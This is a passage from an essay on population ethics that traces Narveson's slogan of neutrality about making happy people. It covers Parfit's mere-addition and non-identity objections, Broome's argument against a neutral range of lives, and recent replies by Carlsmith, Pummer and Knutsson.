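On average, participants thought that adding the happy person improved the world about as much as adding the unhappy person worsened it. This is evidence against both neutrality and the Asymmetry as claims about value.

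A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people find it very hard to ignore a new child's effects on parents and society. To address this problem, Spears had run a further experiment with 264 people and told half of them that everyone else would be just as well off either way, but this made no difference to their answers. Caviola and colleagues did not include such a statement in the studies above, so this is a stronger objection to their results.

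When Caviola and colleagues asked about whole populations, participants did give suffering more weight than happiness. In one study, participants accepted that the happy and unhappy people in a world had equally intense experiences, but on average they still wanted about 62% to be happy before they would call the world better than nothing. The most common answer, however, was 51%, so many participants were weighing happiness and suffering almost equally.

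Bruers (2025) praises the design of Caviola and colleagues' paper but sees an apparent contradiction in its results, because participants gave suffering extra weight when they judged whole populations but not when they judged the addition of one person. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may use different standards for judging a population and for judging a change to it. If so, a couple's decision about having a child is closer to the studies in which happiness and misery counted about equally.

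## The 1973 slogan and what became of neutrality

Narveson's 1973 paper applies the argument about one couple to whole populations. In passages that Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) quote in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, he writes that moral questions presuppose the existence of people and reaches the same two verdicts about happy and miserable children as he did in 1967.

On page 80 of the journal version, Narveson put the view in one sentence: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." "Neutral" is looser than "no duty", and readers have applied it to duties, reasons and value. Arrhenius and Bykvist, for instance, turn the slogan into a claim about what we should do.

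Narveson's examples suggest that his neutrality concerned value as well as duty. He compares a rugged, thinly populated world with one full of cities and varied people. He grants that the second contains more happiness, but finds it "simply odd" to think this makes it morally better. He considers the choice between them a matter of taste, as he had said in 1967 about Smart's universes. He also finds it "repulsive" to think that a community is better for being larger, as if America were a happier country than Canada because it has more people.

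The comparison with Canada is a little unfair to the Total View. A "happier country" normally means one whose people are happier, and nobody thinks that Americans are happier because there are more of them. The Total View implies only that America contains more happiness in total, which is much less strange.

Arrhenius and Bykvist test the view with a more difficult case. Adam and Eve can live alone, or they can accept a slight loss and share the world with billions of others who would be nearly as happy as they are. On Narveson's view they should live alone, because the happiness of the others can't make up for the loss. In another version, Adam and Eve lose nothing, and the newcomers are a billion billion people as happy as they are, plus one who is slightly unhappy. On Narveson's view they should still live alone, because the happy lives don't count as a reason to add the newcomers and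 so can't outweigh the one unhappy life. Arrhenius and Bykvist think Narveson would accept the conclusion about the first version, given what he says about taste.

### Mere addition

Narveson found the Total View repugnant, but in 1973 he also rejected the Average View as a guide to how many people there should be. One difficulty for the Average View is mere addition, which means adding people with lives worth living who affect no one else. Parfit later illustrated it with the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. If the people in the Americas had good lives, but less good than the lives of people elsewhere, the Average View implies that it would have been better for the Americas to be empty.

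We can put numbers on such a case, adding a third outcome that will matter shortly.

| Outcome | People | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 at 10 | 100 | 10 |
| A Plus | 10 at 10 and 10 at 4 | 140 | 7 |
| B | 20 at 8 | 160 | 8 |

On the Average View, A Plus is worse than A, although nobody in A has lost anything. It is even worse than A with one miserable person added at −5, which would have an average of about 8.6. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion and warn that any theory on which mere addition can make things worse is likely to imply it.

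Narveson therefore offered a compromise to people who reject his person-affecting principle but dislike both the Total View and the Average View. They can say that the mere addition of happy people cannot make the world worse. Parfit replied in a note to his 1976 paper that we must also compare A and A Plus with B. B has a higher total than A Plus, a higher average and no inequality, so anyone who accepts the compromise must rank B above A Plus. If A Plus is as good as A, then B is better than A, even though the original ten people have fallen from 10 to 8. Repeating these steps leads to the sort of consequence Narveson wanted to avoid, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people.

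Parfit's reply moves from "not worse" to "as good", but Narveson had claimed only that A Plus is not worse than A. One thing can be no worse than another without being exactly as good. We might think that a certain poet is neither greater nor less great than a certain physicist. If they were exactly equal, one more good poem would make the poet greater. It probably wouldn't, so they are probably not exactly equal. If A and A Plus are related in this way, it does not follow that B is better than A.

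This helps Narveson less than it seems to, because he still cannot say that B is *worse* than A. B is better than A Plus, so if A were better than B, A would also be better than A Plus, which the compromise denies. The same reasoning works with more extreme numbers. Suppose we add 1,000 people at 0.1 to the ten people at 10, for a total of 200. A population of 1,010 people at 0.2 has a total of 202, a higher average and no inequality, so it is better than the mixed population. So a population of 1,010 people with lives barely worth living is not worse than one of ten people with very good lives, a conclusion unlikely to satisfy someone who finds the Total View repugnant.

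Narveson did not need the compromise. On his person-affecting principle, a move from A to B is bad for the original ten and benefits nobody else, because the other ten would not otherwise have existed. So his answer to the Repugnant Conclusion depends on whether that principle is acceptable.

### The identity objection

Parfit's main argument against the principle uses two cases. In the first, a woman wants to become pregnant as soon as possible, but she has an illness that would cause a disability in any child she conceives now. If she waits two months, the illness will be gone and she will have a healthy child. She decides not to wait.

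It seems that she has done something wrong, but it is hard to say to whom. Her child cannot truly say that he would have been healthy if she had waited, because she would then have had a different child, as different from him as a brother or sister. Parfit assumes that the child's life is worth living despite the disability. The child's only alternative was not to exist, so his mother has not made him worse off. Parfit compares him to someone who loses a leg in an operation that saves his life. No principle about making particular people better or worse off can condemn her choice for its effect on the child.

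She may have made things harder for her husband or her other children, but that reply doesn't work in the second case. A community chooses between a short-term and a long-term policy. The short-term policy makes life slightly better for three generations, worse for the fourth, and much worse for several after that. It also changes whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit remarks that even a fuel crisis changes the timing of many conceptions. After a few generations, the people alive under the short-term policy would never have existed under the long-term one. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. It has benefited the people alive now, so a person-affecting principle favours it.

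Parfit finds it most disturbing that the principle gives the later decline no weight at all, rather than just less weight than the earlier gains. This is also a problem for Narveson's statement that future people have rights, which Parfit finds explicitly only in the 1973 paper. A theory of rights might still condemn the short-term policy, because one can violate someone's rights without making that person worse off. But its defenders would have to explain how a policy can violate the rights of people who owe their existence to it and are glad to be alive.

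In one sense, the woman's child would have been better off if she had waited, just as children are taller now than they were a hundred years ago. "Her child" here means whichever child she has. Parfit thinks that a principle using the phrase this way gives good advice deceptively, because it treats several possible children as one person. Narveson has a further reason to avoid this usage, because it changes who is counted, as the king of Fervia did.

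Peter Singer tried a different repair, which was to fix the number of people and not their identities. To compare two policies, we take the smaller of the two populations, count that many of the best-off people under each policy, and ask which group is better off. Parfit showed that this can lead us in a circle. Here is an example of the kind he described:

- Population 1 has 10 people at 10.
- Population 2 has 10 people at 11 and 10 at 7.
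- Population 3 has 20 people at 9.5 and 20 at 5.

Under Singer's rule, population 2 is better than population 1 because its best ten people are at 11. Population 3 is better than population 2 because its best twenty are at 9.5, while the average in population 2 is 9. But population 1 is better than population 3 because the best ten people in population 3 are only at 9.5. A planner who followed the rule would therefore have a reason to reject every option.

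Parfit came to prefer a wider person-affecting principle. On the version that Arrhenius and Bykvist describe, one outcome is worse for people than a second if the first would be less good for the people who exist in it than the second would be for the people who exist in the second. The woman should then wait, since a healthy life would be better for the child she would have later than a life with the disability would be for the child she would have now. Parfit (2017) opposes the principle that no act is wrong if it is worse for no one, which he calls the "Narrow Deontic Principle". But the wider principle counts how good a life is for a child who would otherwise never have existed. It is hard to count this when comparing two possible children and then refuse to count it when the alternative is no child.

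### Can a range of lives be neutral?

In a further note to his 1976 paper, Parfit describes a second woman, who intends to conceive in a few months. If she has a treatment now, her child will be healthy. If she refuses it, the same child will have a disability. She could also remain childless. Refusing the treatment is worse than having it, because refusing makes her child worse off. But suppose one act is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Then refusing the treatment is no worse than remaining childless, and remaining childless is no worse than having the treatment. Parfit calls this result embarrassing.

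Broome developed a general argument with this structure in *Weighing Lives* (2004) and in the 2005 paper. He quotes Narveson's slogan, calls the idea behind it "the intuition of neutrality", and says he shares it. Difficulty arises when we try to state the intuition precisely as a claim about value.

Suppose that adding a child at happiness level 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same child at level 9. Then the two additions must be equally good, because two things that are each equal to a third are equal to each other. But adding the child at 9 is better, because the child is better off and nobody is worse off. So at most one level of happiness can be neutral in this sense, although the intuition was supposed to cover a wide range of happy lives.

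Some theories have a single neutral level. On the Average View, adding a person makes no difference if that person is exactly as happy as the average. Critical-level utilitarianism, which Broome (1996) examines in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, sets one level above which an extra life makes the world better and below which it makes the world worse. Neither theory is neutral about adding happy people in general.

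We can keep a range of neutral lives by saying that adding a child in that range is neither better nor worse than adding nobody, and not exactly as good either. The poet and the physicist are related in the same way. A life at 9 can then be better than a life at 5 even though neither is better or worse than having no child, which avoids the contradiction.

The cost is that adding a person can cancel a loss to somebody else. Suppose there is one existing person.

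| Outcome | Existing person | Child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No child | 10 | none |
| Child at 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Child at 9, with a loss | 8 | 9 |

The third outcome is better than the second, since the child gains 4 and the existing person loses only 2. If the third were worse than having no child, the second would be worse still, and adding a child at 5 would not be neutral. So the third outcome is not worse than having no child, although the existing person has lost 2 and the only other difference is a supposedly neutral addition. Most people who say they are neutral about extra people mean that adding them does not change the rest of the calculation. In that sense of neutrality, the existing person's loss should make the third outcome worse than having no child.

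On Narveson's person-affecting view, the loss remains, but Adam and Eve should then prefer a slight gain for themselves to billions of happy lives. Broome eventually gave up the intuition of neutrality, at least as a claim about value, and accepted that there is only one neutral level, though where it lies may be vague.

The issue affects public policy, because most large policies change how many people will live. The Economist quotes Broome as saying in 2001 that he had never seen the effect on population listed among the harms or benefits of global warming. He thought the people who make these valuations assume that changes in population are ethically neutral. Leaving extra lives out would be harmless if they had no effect on the comparison, but it is a mistake if they make outcomes hard to compare. In that case, a policy that changes the population by millions could be neither better nor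 worse than doing nothing, even when it clearly hurts people already alive.

Broome's argument is a much weaker objection to neutrality about duties. A couple may have no duty to have a child, but a duty to give any child they do have a life at 9 if they can. This is Narveson's conditional from 1967, and it does not imply that a child at 5 is exactly as good as no child. Parfit dealt with the second woman in a similar way. He claimed that it is not wrong for her to remain childless and, since refusing the treatment *is* wrong, concluded that refusing must be worse than remaining childless. This seems right about what she should do, but it is odd as a claim about value. Her child would have a life worth living at 5, and its existence would count as worse than no child only because she could have given it a life at 9. Frick can accept that kind of dependence on the available options, for the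 reasons he gives in defence of the Asymmetry, but economists who want one ranking of outcomes cannot.

### Narveson's restatement

Narveson returned to the subject in 2017, partly because of Parfit's cases. He still denies that birth confers anything on anyone, but he grants that a child's expected happiness is a reason to have the child. He suggests that readers may have misunderstood his early papers on this point, which is hard to reconcile with his 1967 paper, where he denied that there was any such reason.

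Narveson now divides morality into rules backed by threats of punishment and rules that rely on praise and blame. The happiness of a possible child belongs only to the second part. Society may force people to have children, or stop them, only if their choice would be bad for actual people. Failing to help others does not count as harming them, so a couple may spend their money on a child of their own even if it would do more good elsewhere. If the child will be very expensive to care for, the parents should bear the cost, and having the child is wrong or irresponsible if they cannot.

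This changes his view of miserable children too. He argues that expecting a bad result for the child is not a ground for stopping its parents from having it, because there is nobody to harm before the child exists. He mentions an exception for a child who would have a horrible disease and soon die of it, but does not explain how the exception fits with this argument. So in this paper he comes close to reversing both of his early verdicts.

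The paper also relies heavily on claims about economics. Narveson argues that people create resources, so a larger population will have more to share. He doubts that climate change is urgent, and knows that this goes against what he calls the "received" view. If he is wrong, having children may burden other people more than he allows. He also argues that a woman may have a child even if this prevents somebody in the future from having one, or from having one who is as happy, because we owe nothing to a merely possible person. But the future person who is prevented from having a child may be someone who will exist in any case. Narveson said in 1973 that future people have rights, so he would need to explain why that person's loss does not count.

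### The slogan today

Philosophers still quote the slogan, often to reject it. In *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, Carlsmith (2021) says that creating someone with a wonderful life is doing something very significant and worthwhile *for that person*. The golden rule does not settle the dispute with Narveson, because it is about how to treat others, and he denies there is anyone to treat before conception. Carlsmith can answer, as Parfit did, that the person we create has a reason to be grateful. Carlsmith also leaves open how much the reason to create happy people weighs against other considerations, so one can accept this argument and still think couples may stay childless.

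In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer thinks that Narveson is wrong and that adding happy people makes the world better in one way. If so, the number of people who could live in the future matters enormously. Pummer says that we would then have an overwhelmingly strong reason to help our descendants settle other planets, whereas if Narveson were right we would have little or no reason. Readers who find this demand absurd may take it as support for the slogan, but the slogan still faces Parfit's objection about the end of human history, which does not depend on any duty to settle other planets.

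Knutsson (2024) also rejects neutrality, but because he ranks an empty population above every other. He agrees with Narveson that adding people never makes things better in itself, and he cites the last page of the 1967 paper, where Narveson says there is no moral point in there being a human race, as an early statement of what he considers the right answer. But he thinks that lives contain suffering and no positive welfare that could make up for it. On this view, no one is happy in the sense Narveson intended, so there are no happy people to be neutral about.
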